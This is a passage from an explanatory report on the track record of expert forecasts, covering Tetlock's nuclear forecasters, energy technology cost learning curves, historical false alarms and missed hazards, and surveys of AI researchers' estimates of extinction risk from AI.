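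Tetlock's team therefore measured calibration separately, with the same kind of formula that Foster and Vohra use. The nuclear experts and the border experts both had an error of 0.002, or a typical gap of four to five percentage points. These are good results, but the questions made them easier to achieve, because most of the events didn't happen and about 65% of all the answers were zero.

The scale was also too coarse to test small probabilities. Forecasters could choose only multiples of 10%, and they had to round down to zero if the chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%. So the study can't show whether experts can tell a 1% risk from a 5% risk, the sort of distinction that matters when estimating the risk of extinction. The samples were small, with only 4 nuclear experts in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and the experts had to answer for about one country a minute.

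Averaging several people's long-range probabilities produced more accurate forecasts than the average individual's, and the gain was largest at 25 years. This kind of pooling averages probabilities for the same event, so it avoids the mistake of averaging percentiles.

The other finding is that most forecasters who gave at least a 10% risk for the first five years raised their later estimates by less than a constant risk would imply. If the chance of an event is f in each period and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ, so a 10% risk every five years becomes a 41% risk over 25 years. The forecasters may have stayed too close to their first number or thought that the risk would fall.

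In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear experts gave an average of 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the experts would have had the worse average score, 0.85 against 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the true risk might have been 5% a year, in which case the world was lucky, or a billion times smaller. The two groups gave nearly the same estimates for the century up to 2097, 40% and 42%, so the experts' better record so far gives little reason to change the long-range estimate.

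## How well have experts forecast the progress of new technologies?

Tetlock's nuclear experts did well on a question that was partly technical, since a country has to be able to build a bomb before it can declare one. Energy researchers have tested experts on the more purely technical question of how fast new energy technologies will get cheaper. Costs are easy to measure, and researchers have often asked for ranges as well as best guesses, so the answers show both which way experts err and how overconfident they are. Researchers can also compare the answers with a simple forecast that the past trend will continue.

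### Two rules for extending a trend

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time manufacturers double the total number they have ever made. As a formula, Wright's law is:

cost = a × x^(−b)

Here x is the number of units made so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how fast the cost per unit falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost per unit by 2^(−b), so if b is 0.32, each doubling cuts it by about 20%. This percentage is called the learning rate.

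Moore's law began as a 1965 observation about computer chips by Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel. As a general forecasting rule, it is the claim that the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage every year, however many units people make. The price of solar panels, for example, fell by about 10% a year between 1980 and 2013.

Suppose a battery costs $100 today. The total number ever made has been doubling every two years, and each doubling has cut the cost by 20%. That works out at about 10.6% a year, so both rules fit the past equally well. They give different forecasts for ten years from now only if the pace of production changes:

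| Total production doubles every... | Wright's law | Moore's law |
|---|---|---|
| year | $11 | $33 |
| two years, as before | $33 | $33 |
| five years | $64 | $33 |

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six forecasting rules on 62 technologies. They fitted each rule to the data up to some past year, then checked its forecasts against what happened next, a method called hindcasting. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind.

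These rules still require judgment. Someone who uses Wright's law has to forecast production and decide whose production counts, since manufacturers in one country may or may not learn from those elsewhere. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows that different reasonable choices lead to very different cost forecasts for electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen, even with the same learning rate.

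### Experts against the trend

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked two sets of cost forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. One set came from earlier expert elicitations, and they produced the other using four models based on Wright's and Moore's laws.

The models' ranges, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' medians were also closer to the true cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an article from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre. But both the models and the experts tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall. Their median forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies.

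These five misses in the same direction are weaker evidence than they seem. The forecasts looked no more than ten years ahead, and Meng and colleagues think that government policies and market forces probably pushed costs down across the whole energy sector. If so, the misses partly share a cause and shouldn't count as five independent errors. The team doesn't conclude that models beat experts in general. A technology that hardly anyone has built yet often has no trend to extend, so experts may be the only source of a forecast.

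Other forecasts of the same period were also too cautious. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* compares the models that economists use to plan energy policy with what happened to solar power from 2010 to 2020. The models projected that solar costs would fall by 2.6% a year, but costs fell by about 15% a year. Over a decade, those rates compound to falls of 23% and 80%.

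Batteries are a more extreme case. A curve fitted to 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks showed battery packs reaching about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, according to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025). Packs reached that price in 2024. The paper's preferred forecast is $27 in 2050, based on a learning rate of 28%, meaning that the price falls 28% each time total production doubles. Four doublings would bring the price from $100 to $27. At the recent growth rate of 60% a year, that would take about six years, so even this forecast must assume that growth slows a lot.

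### The wind surveys of 2015 and 2020

Two surveys of wind power experts show how the experts responded to their own errors. In 2015, 163 experts estimated how the cost of electricity from new wind farms would change. The median expert expected it to fall by 24% to 30% by 2030, depending on the type of wind farm. The experts also gave a low-cost scenario, and thought there was only a 10% chance that costs would fall below it.

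Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021), in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, checked those answers five years later. Between 2014 and 2019, the cost of onshore wind fell by 28% to 36%, depending on the source, and the cost of offshore wind fell by 28% to 49%. Both fell far more than the median expert had expected for those years, even in the low-cost scenario.

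Wiser and colleagues suggest several reasons why the cost of wind power fell more than experts had predicted. Governments increasingly used auctions to choose who would build wind farms, which put pressure on developers to cut costs. Turbines also grew faster than the experts had predicted. Interest rates and steel prices fell too. The experts had been told to ignore such changes, but allowing for them closes only a small part of the gap.

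Extrapolating from past trends wouldn't have produced better forecasts here. Over the long term, each doubling of the world's onshore wind capacity had cut costs by 10% to 20%. From 2014 to 2019 the rate was 35% to 46%, so someone using Wright's law would have underestimated the fall by about as much as the median expert did. Offshore costs had risen from 2000 to 2014, and someone extending that trend would have wrongly predicted further rises. The experts correctly predicted that offshore costs would start to fall, but underestimated how fast.

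The more accurate of the 2015 experts tended to expect lower costs and to leave a wider gap between their median and low-cost scenarios. For offshore wind, a small group the researchers had identified in advance as leading experts did better than the rest. Whether an expert worked for a manufacturer, a university or a government made no detectable difference to accuracy.

The wind experts were too pessimistic, although Wiser and colleagues had worried that they might exaggerate what their own technology could do. People often suspect insiders of this, including AI researchers who expect fast progress. The wind record is a reason not to assume that insiders' forecasts are inflated, but one industry over five years can't show that they never are.

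The second survey, in 2020, had 140 respondents. Their forecasts of costs in 2050 were lower than the 2015 group's by 43% for onshore wind, 54% for offshore turbines fixed to the seabed and 45% for floating ones. *Expert Predictions about the Future of Onshore and Offshore Wind Energy* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021), a presentation of the same survey, adds that the middle half of estimates in 2020 barely overlapped with the middle half in 2015.

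Yet both groups predicted similar percentage reductions in cost, with the 2020 group starting from a much lower cost. For onshore wind, the 2020 group's answers imply a learning rate of about 13%, which is in line with the long-term trend and far below the rate of the previous five years, which they treated as an exception.

That may have been wise. Costs rose in 2024, by 3% for onshore wind and 4% for offshore, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025). The agency's next report, *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* by Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026), puts the average cost at $33 per megawatt-hour for onshore wind and $78 for offshore, and describes onshore costs as levelling off. These figures are global averages, and most of the experts in the survey were describing projects in Europe or North America, so the figures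 can't show whether the 2020 forecasts were right. But anyone who concluded from the first survey that costs always fall faster than experts expect would have been wrong about 2024.

### Why experts were too cautious, and what might help

One explanation is social pressure. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in costs within ten years, even though solar power has achieved this. Another is that people struggle to imagine how many small improvements add up. In *Informed investments in clean energy technologies*, Trancik, Baker and colleagues (2025) call the general idea the pessimism hypothesis, which holds that experts focus too much on known obstacles and overlook ways around them. They say researchers still need to test it.

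Experts may also focus too narrowly on the technology itself. For example, auctions did a lot to make wind power cheaper, but an engineer who specializes in turbine blades could easily overlook them. In a pilot study, forecasters briefed on the policies, economics and social factors that might shape a technology gave wider ranges than forecasters who had no help. Wider ranges should help people whose ranges are usually too narrow, though they aren't always better.

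Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much builders had to customise them, rather than what the technology would cost. They then estimated its learning rate from older technologies with similar ratings. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) reports that the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100% for three technologies, including solar panels and onshore wind. Wide ranges would make high overlap easier to achieve. Still, the method has the advantage of basing its forecast on past data and on things experts can observe now.

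### Technologies that disappointed

Experts have overestimated some technologies. Trancik and colleagues say that forecasters were too pessimistic about renewables but too optimistic about nuclear energy and about bioenergy with carbon capture, which means burning plants for power and storing the carbon dioxide. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament also overestimated green hydrogen and carbon capture. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would find a way to control fusion within two decades, but sixty years later there was still no fusion power station.

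Manufacturers make solar panels and batteries in huge numbers and so get many chances to improve them, whereas a nuclear power station is a large construction project and builders complete few of them. This could explain why the errors go in opposite directions. Meng and colleagues' forecasts for 2030 will provide a test, because their models predict lower costs than the experts do for technologies that consist of many small identical units, and higher costs for those that don't.

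Companies and journalists have also been too optimistic. In 2016, Ford, General Motors and Volkswagen all predicted driverless cars by 2020 or sooner, according to Arthur D. Little's *Take off or trough?*. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* checked 40 technologies that MIT's magazine Technology Review had picked as coming breakthroughs, and found that only 4 had passed $10 billion in sales. That sales threshold is demanding, and a magazine has to choose ideas that are new enough to be interesting. The paper argues that the magazine probably paid too much attention to scientific discoveries, and that it would be better to look for products that are already improving quickly, as computer chips did for decades.

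Experts appear to underestimate progress if we sample solar power, wind and batteries, but to overestimate it if we sample nuclear power and driverless cars. Neither sample gives us a general correction to apply to forecasts of AI progress.

### Grading forecasts from decades ago

Reviews of long-range forecasts cover a wider mix of technologies, but old predictions are hard to grade. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Judges later rated about 45% of the forecasts accurate, according to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. If "very likely" meant an 80% or 90% chance, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident.

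The 45% is hard to interpret, however. Many of the forecasts were ambiguous, including one that predicted "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills". A generous judge could count any new exercise class as fulfilling it, while a strict judge might require something that would have surprised people in 1967. Forecasters can also score well by predicting things that everyone already expects. Nobody asked other experts at the time how likely they thought the same 100 innovations were, so it is impossible to say whether getting 45% right took any skill.

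*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, 2013) looked at a broader collection of forecasts and found that when forecasters got the date wrong, they were as likely to be too early as too late. This suggests that the energy results reflect certain technologies in a certain decade more than a general habit of experts. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, which is mildly encouraging for AI forecasts, but Fye could not determine why from the data.

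Fye also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods such as trend extrapolation were best at predicting when. Gasarch's guesses about the Unique Games Conjecture fit this pattern. He was right that it would be proved, which OpenAI's models did in October 2026, but mostly wrong about when.

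## When experts judged the dangers of new technologies, which way did they err?

Experts can misjudge the dangers of a new technology in two ways. A false alarm is a warning about a danger that wasn't real, such as the old advice to keep peanuts away from babies. A missed hazard is a real danger that people denied or overlooked, such as asbestos, a fireproof mineral that builders used for most of the twentieth century although its dust causes cancer.

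Like the medical reversal studies, the record on new technologies is lopsided. Missed hazards are much easier to find than false alarms.

### Why false alarms are hard to count

A missed hazard eventually produces victims, and doctors can count them. No harm follows a false alarm, but none follows a correct warning either if people act on it in time.

In the 1990s, programmers warned that older software, which stored years as two digits, would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. Companies and governments spent huge sums on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Either the repairs worked or the danger was never that great. Some countries did much less and also had few failures, which suggests that part of the work was unnecessary. But those countries were using software that companies elsewhere had already fixed.

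It also takes more evidence to show that something is safe than to show that it is harmful. A few good studies can show that a chemical causes cancer, but no study can rule out every small or delayed effect. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had placed only one substance in its category for those that probably don't cause cancer in humans.

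### A collection of missed hazards

The best-known record of misjudged dangers is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, from 2001. The agency asked scientists to write the histories of 14 hazards and to say, for each one, when the first credible warning came, what the authorities did about it, and what losses resulted from their action or inaction.

All 14 cases are missed hazards. The editors chose well-known cases in which the harm was already clear, so the collection can't show how often experts miss hazards. Most chapter authors had also taken part in the events they described, which the editors disclosed. For example, Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had discovered the ozone hole. Such authors knew the material well, but they were also judging disputes in which they had taken a side. In *Late lessons from early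 warnings*, a 2002 review of the collection, Maynard agreed that people should clearly have paid more attention to the warnings in some cases, but found other cases less clear.

Asbestos is one of the clear cases. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll linked the dust to lung cancer. Britain didn't decide to ban white asbestos until 1998. By then asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain, and another 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos cancers were expected in western Europe over the next 35 years.

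This was a terrible failure, but not obviously one by experts. Deane and Doll were right about the danger, and Deane was an inspector with no product to sell. Manufacturers, who had an obvious financial reason to keep selling asbestos, did so, and governments let them.

The same report describes a hazard that most experts did miss, though it wasn't a new technology. In 1854 the physician John Snow argued that contaminated water was spreading cholera in London. The Royal College of Physicians rejected his theory as "untenable", and the authorities' medical advisers blamed the air instead. These experts underestimated the danger from the water and overestimated the danger from the air, so a single consensus can err in both directions.

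Histories that begin with the first credible warning also make warnings look more reliable than they were. Deane's note seems prophetic now, but how much weight it deserved in 1898 depends on how many similar warnings from factory inspectors proved wrong, and the 14 histories don't include those.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added other missed hazards, including leaded petrol, mercury poisoning and second-hand smoke. The editors chose the topics with advice from the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of scientists who work on environmental and occupational disease. They concluded that the evidence had been more than enough to act on much earlier, and that businesses had been slow and sometimes obstructive.

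### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The 2001 volume's editors wanted to include some false alarms and asked industry representatives for examples. The representatives pointed to an American publication with about 25. The editors offered to print the strongest half dozen, but after a closer look the representatives decided that the cases weren't robust enough.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner then searched more systematically in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). They reviewed the literature, interviewed experts and compiled 88 cases that someone had described as an overreaction. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk wasn't there. They relied on international scientific reviews where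 these existed, then national reviews, and otherwise journal articles. Hansen and Tickner retold the results in the 2013 volume.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| No government acted on the warning | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
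| Precaution might create another risk | 6 | Banning nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were also American. In 1977 the government required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that gave rats bladder cancer, but scientists later found that it doesn't do this in humans. Regulators were slow to approve irradiated food although reviews had found it safe to eat. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a crop disease to return. The disease returned but did much less damage.

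Hansen and Tickner's count doesn't establish their conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed hazards, because they never counted missed hazards in a comparable way. The 88 cases are accusations of overreaction, most of them from a small number of books and reports by critics, so the count measures how well those critics' complaints hold up. It leaves out sound warnings that nobody disputed and false alarms that everyone has forgotten.

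The count also depends on how a false alarm is defined. Several large studies showed that the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism, but the claim that it does persuaded many British parents not to vaccinate their children. This doesn't count as a false alarm because no government restricted the vaccine. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but someone who wants to know how often warnings are wrong should include it. It still wouldn't be a false alarm by expert consensus, since the warning came from a study of 12 children and health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

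Other reasonable ways of counting the cases give very different results. Among just the 4 false alarms and the 28 real risks, one warning in eight (12.5%) was false. If all 11 warnings that governments ignored were false, the share would be 15 out of 43, or 35%. That is probably too high, because one of the 11 was about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. If those 11 and the 32 unsettled cases all turned out to be false, the share would reach 63%.

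Some critics think the team was too quick to call risks real. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the criteria could classify even nonexistent risks as real. For example, he says the team treated statistical associations as proven causes and took regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. The list gives his complaint some support, since it classes the flavour enhancer MSG as a real risk even though the US Food and Drug Administration considers it generally safe.

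The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental regulation, complains in an article on Cambridge Network that the confidence threshold is subjective and that the study treats the safety of genetically modified crops as unsettled. It also says the study treats the MMR question as unsettled, which is a mistake. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the 88 cases slightly differently but are confident that few would qualify as false alarms.

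A fairer count would start from a list of warnings compiled without regard to how they turned out. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, took a similar approach to comparing how strictly the two regulate risks. They drew 100 risks at random from 2,878 in published lists, because choosing prominent cases invites bias. The political scientist David Vogel had concluded from a number of prominent cases that Europe overtook the United States in strictness after 1990. The random sample showed at most a modest shift, and Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, attribute the disagreement mainly to how each side chose its cases. Sampling warnings at random would remove that bias, but researchers would still have to decide which warnings were true. Hansen and Tickner found the evidence too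 uncertain for that in 32 of their 88 cases.

### The Space Shuttle

Few people who judge a technology's dangers state a probability that events can test, but NASA's staff did so for the Space Shuttle. After the Shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The working engineers gave the higher figures and management gave the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

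NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times before retiring it in 2011, and lost two orbiters, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003. If the risk was 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of losing at least two was about 39%. If it was the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, the chance was about one in a million. NASA changed the Shuttle after the first accident, so the flights weren't identical trials, but no plausible correction for that would make the managers' figure credible.

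NASA had no consensus to overturn, and averaging the two groups' estimates wouldn't have helped much. Their geometric mean, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, is about 1 in 3,200. NASA lost Shuttles almost 50 times as often.

Feynman suggested two explanations for the managers' confidence. They may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success to keep the money coming, or they may have sincerely believed their estimate because they hardly communicated with their own engineers. The engineers also depended on the Shuttle for their jobs, so having a stake in a technology doesn't always make people play down its dangers. But the managers had to defend the programme in public and were further from the hardware.

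NASA officials also misread past flights, in which hot gas had repeatedly eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets, without causing a disaster. Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* recounts how they took this as a sign that the seals were resilient. Feynman compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

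Nuclear engineers had produced a similarly wide range. In 1975 the Rasmussen report, a study of American reactors, put the chance of an accident like the later one at Three Mile Island at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 for each year a reactor runs. Hansen and Tickner note that it didn't allow for human error. The accident came in 1979, when the United States had about 70 reactors. With that many, the high figure implies such an accident every three or four years, and the low one about every 350 years. One accident can't show that such a wide range was wrong, but it makes the low end look much too optimistic.

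### Warnings that didn't come true

The swine flu scare of 1976 is the best-documented false alarm in which experts agreed. The danger came from a virus, but the experts also had to judge a technology, a new vaccine for a whole country. In January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. According to Hansen and Tickner, scientists believed new strains usually appeared in small numbers late in one flu season and caused epidemics in the next. Two theories about flu cycles suggested a major epidemic was due soon, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing one.

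In March, President Ford asked the country's leading flu and public health experts what to do, and they voted unanimously to vaccinate everyone. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when the government suspended the programme. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal nerve disease, was affecting about one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with less than one in a million unvaccinated people.

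The vote was unanimous, but some experts had doubts. One member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but the committee never properly discussed his idea. Several of the experts who met Ford felt he had already decided. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, saw only minor symptoms, and concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely.

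Even so, an expert could have thought an epidemic unlikely and still voted yes, so the vote doesn't show that the experts misjudged the odds. The programme had a budget of $135 million, and the flu pandemic of 1957 had cost the United States about $7 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented a loss of that size, a 2% chance of a pandemic would have been enough to justify the budget, even without counting the lives it might save. But the experts clearly underestimated the vaccine's risks, since many of them assumed that it was safe.

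A few critics suspected that the programme was meant to enrich vaccine manufacturers. Fear of blame more likely influenced the officials, who would clearly have been at fault if they had done nothing and an epidemic had followed.

The biologists who first called for caution about recombinant DNA had different incentives, because they wanted to use the technique, which joins genes from different organisms. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments because altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with safety measures that matched the risk, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. They were agreeing on how to proceed under uncertainty, and did not conclude that a disaster was likely.

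No outbreak followed, though the safety measures might have prevented one. Over the following years, the US government relaxed its rules and laboratories everywhere took up the technique, and there was still no outbreak. This suggests that the danger from ordinary experiments was much smaller than some had feared. The biologists are unlikely to have exaggerated for profit, since raising the alarm delayed their own research, but doing so let them draft the rules before politicians could.

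The famine forecasts of the late 1960s were bolder. In his 1968 bestseller The Population Bomb, the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines that decade killed a small fraction of that number. New varieties of wheat and rice helped India and other countries grow far more food. It is hard to argue that Ehrlich's warning prevented the harm, because he had said it was too late for any crash programme to do so, and plant breeders had begun their work long before his book appeared.

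Ehrlich had allies, but the people who knew most about farming had reached no consensus, and many agricultural economists expected food production to keep up with population. Ehrlich was known as a scientist for his research on butterflies. His warning made him famous years before anyone could check it. A more cautious book would probably have sold fewer copies, though he may have been completely sincere.

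### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The European Environment Agency dates the signal for action to that year, although nobody had observed damage yet. Manufacturers disputed the theory. In 1977 the United States banned CFCs in aerosols, several years before most of Europe.

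Farman and two colleagues reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol, describing the controls as "precautionary measures". By then many atmospheric scientists accepted that CFCs were a threat, and measurements over the next few years established the cause of the hole.

People acted on the warning about the ozone layer, but we can still tell that it was right because scientists could measure the damage as it happened. There was no such measurement for the millennium bug. The scientists who gave the ozone warning underestimated part of the danger, since none of their models predicted a hole over Antarctica. Even so, critics of regulation called the destruction of the ozone layer a false alarm. It is one of the 28 alleged overreactions that Hansen and Tickner class as real risks.

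The companies that made CFCs had money at stake. DuPont, the largest producer, opposed regulation for years, then supported international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell substitutes. Molina and Rowland also benefited from their warning, sharing a Nobel Prize in 1995, but only after other scientists had confirmed their work.

### Do people with a stake play down the danger?

In the asbestos, CFC and Shuttle cases, the people who had to sell or defend the technology thought it safest. Hansen and Tickner cite the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette's explanation that many risk assessments are carried out by people with a vested interest in the technology, and their risk estimates are typically too low. One reason is that nobody can list every way a technology might fail, and assessors usually treat the failures they haven't thought of as impossible. Assessors with no stake in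 the technology could make the same mistake.

Government agencies also have reasons to stay quiet about a danger. Once they acknowledge it, the public expects them to act, and the industry may accuse them of causing hysteria. Yet in 1976 similar officials rushed to start a vaccine programme. One difference is that asbestos regulation threatened a large industry, while the vaccine programme didn't threaten any business. Someone predicting which way officials will err could start by asking who would pay for the precaution.

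These cases don't support a general rule that experts exaggerate or underestimate dangers. They give better grounds for adjusting an estimate according to who made it. When people who profit from a technology call it safe, they are more likely to be underestimating the danger than overestimating it. A warning that goes against the interests of the person who gives it, like those from the Asilomar biologists, is more likely to be sincere. It can still be wrong, as theirs largely was, because sincere people may also know very little about a danger that nobody has yet observed.

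## What do AI researchers say about the risk, and do they agree?

AI researchers have a stake in the technology they study, and some warn of a danger that nobody has yet observed. The main record of what they think as a group is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The team looked for the email address of everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and reached 18,459 people, of whom 15% answered.

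Katja Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts, ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025 she described the results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods, but they don't seem to have appeared. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) still treat the 2023 survey, which was taken less than a year after ChatGPT's release, as the latest large one.

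### Three questions about extinction

Each respondent got one of three questions at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the period:

| Cause and period | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances", no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
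| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems", no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance.

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. Suppose ten researchers answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. The median is 5% but the mean is 16.4%, and the two highest answers account for almost three quarters of that. The real answers to the first question had a similar shape. The middle half spanned 19 percentage points, and since no answer can be below zero, at least a quarter of respondents must have said 19% or more.

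Headlines in January 2024 reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. That figure is the median, so it would be the same whether everyone above it had said 6% or 100%. Averaging the researchers' probabilities, as Tetlock's team did with its long-range forecasters, gives 16%, but a few people who are nearly certain of disaster can raise the mean a lot. Anyone who starts from what AI researchers think therefore has to choose between these two numbers before discounting anything.

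### How the wording moved the answers

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet people asked about control gave higher answers than people asked the general question. With groups this large, chance would produce such a gap in the means less than one time in a hundred, and the medians in the 2022 survey were also 10% for the control question and 5% for the general one. This may be because a specific danger is easier to picture than a general one.

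The mean was only 1.8 points lower with the 100-year limit than without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Either respondents expected any catastrophe to come within a century, or they paid little attention to the limit.

All respondents also answered a fourth question, in which they were to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of extremely bad. The median for the extremely bad outcome was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. If anything, these answers should have been higher than the others, because the question assumed powerful machines would arrive and someone could call outcomes other than extinction extremely bad. Perhaps some respondents think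 humans could lose power without the result being so terrible. It is also harder to give one outcome 80% when dividing the total among five.

The wording mattered even more for dates. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation seems to be just a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the dates are so far apart. The question about occupations came after others about specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded respondents of obstacles to automation.

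Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that it destroys humanity or permanently ruins humanity's future. Those who first saw the odds of some unlikely events gave much lower estimates, and answers to different versions of the question differed by a factor of almost a million. AI Impacts likewise raises the concern that someone unused to probabilities might write 5% for a chance closer to 0.01%. People also use 5% and 10% as round numbers for "unlikely but possible".

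AI researchers work with numbers more than most graduates do, so they may be less easily swayed. On the extinction questions, the median answer was 9% among those who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines and 5% among those who had thought about them little. If 5% were a careless way of writing a tiny number, we might expect people who had thought more to give lower answers. But people who worry about a danger also tend to think about it more, which could explain the higher median. Nobody seems to have given AI researchers the same examples of unlikely events, which would test this directly.

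### Why other surveys give such different figures

Other surveys since then appear to contradict the 5%:

| Who answered | What they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 4,250 AI researchers, published 2025 | Open questions about AI | About 3% named existential risk |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
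| 89 people at a Harvard talk, March 2026 | Chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI if companies proceed largely unimpeded | Median between 40% and 60% |
| 272 AI specialists, late 2025 | Chance of a catastrophe from each of 24 AI risks within five years | Mean of at least 10% for 18 risks |

The first of these, by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London, let researchers answer in their own words. Its 3% is a share of people, while the 5% from AI authors is a probability, so the two measure different things. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity could easily write about misinformation instead, because it is already happening. The 2023 survey suggests that many would. When it listed eleven worrying scenarios, 86% of respondents said that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. The answers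 to the open questions therefore show that few AI researchers bring up extinction unprompted, though the rest may still consider it possible.

AI Impacts also criticises how the London team recruited people. Only 4% of those invited took part, the team didn't make clear how it chose whom to invite, and it apparently excluded 20% of the completed surveys. AI Impacts is defending a rival survey, but a 4% response rate does leave more room for bias than the rival survey's 15%.

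The 59 safety leaders had all accepted invitations to a summit on existential risk and agreed to share their answers publicly. Nobody answered below 5%, which isn't surprising because people who think the danger is tiny seldom make a career of preventing it. The highest answer was 95%. Having thought about the subject explains only a small part of the gap between the leaders and AI authors, since AI authors who had thought about it a lot still had a median of just 9%. The leaders' question also covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, not just AI, and they didn't all read it the same way. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad.

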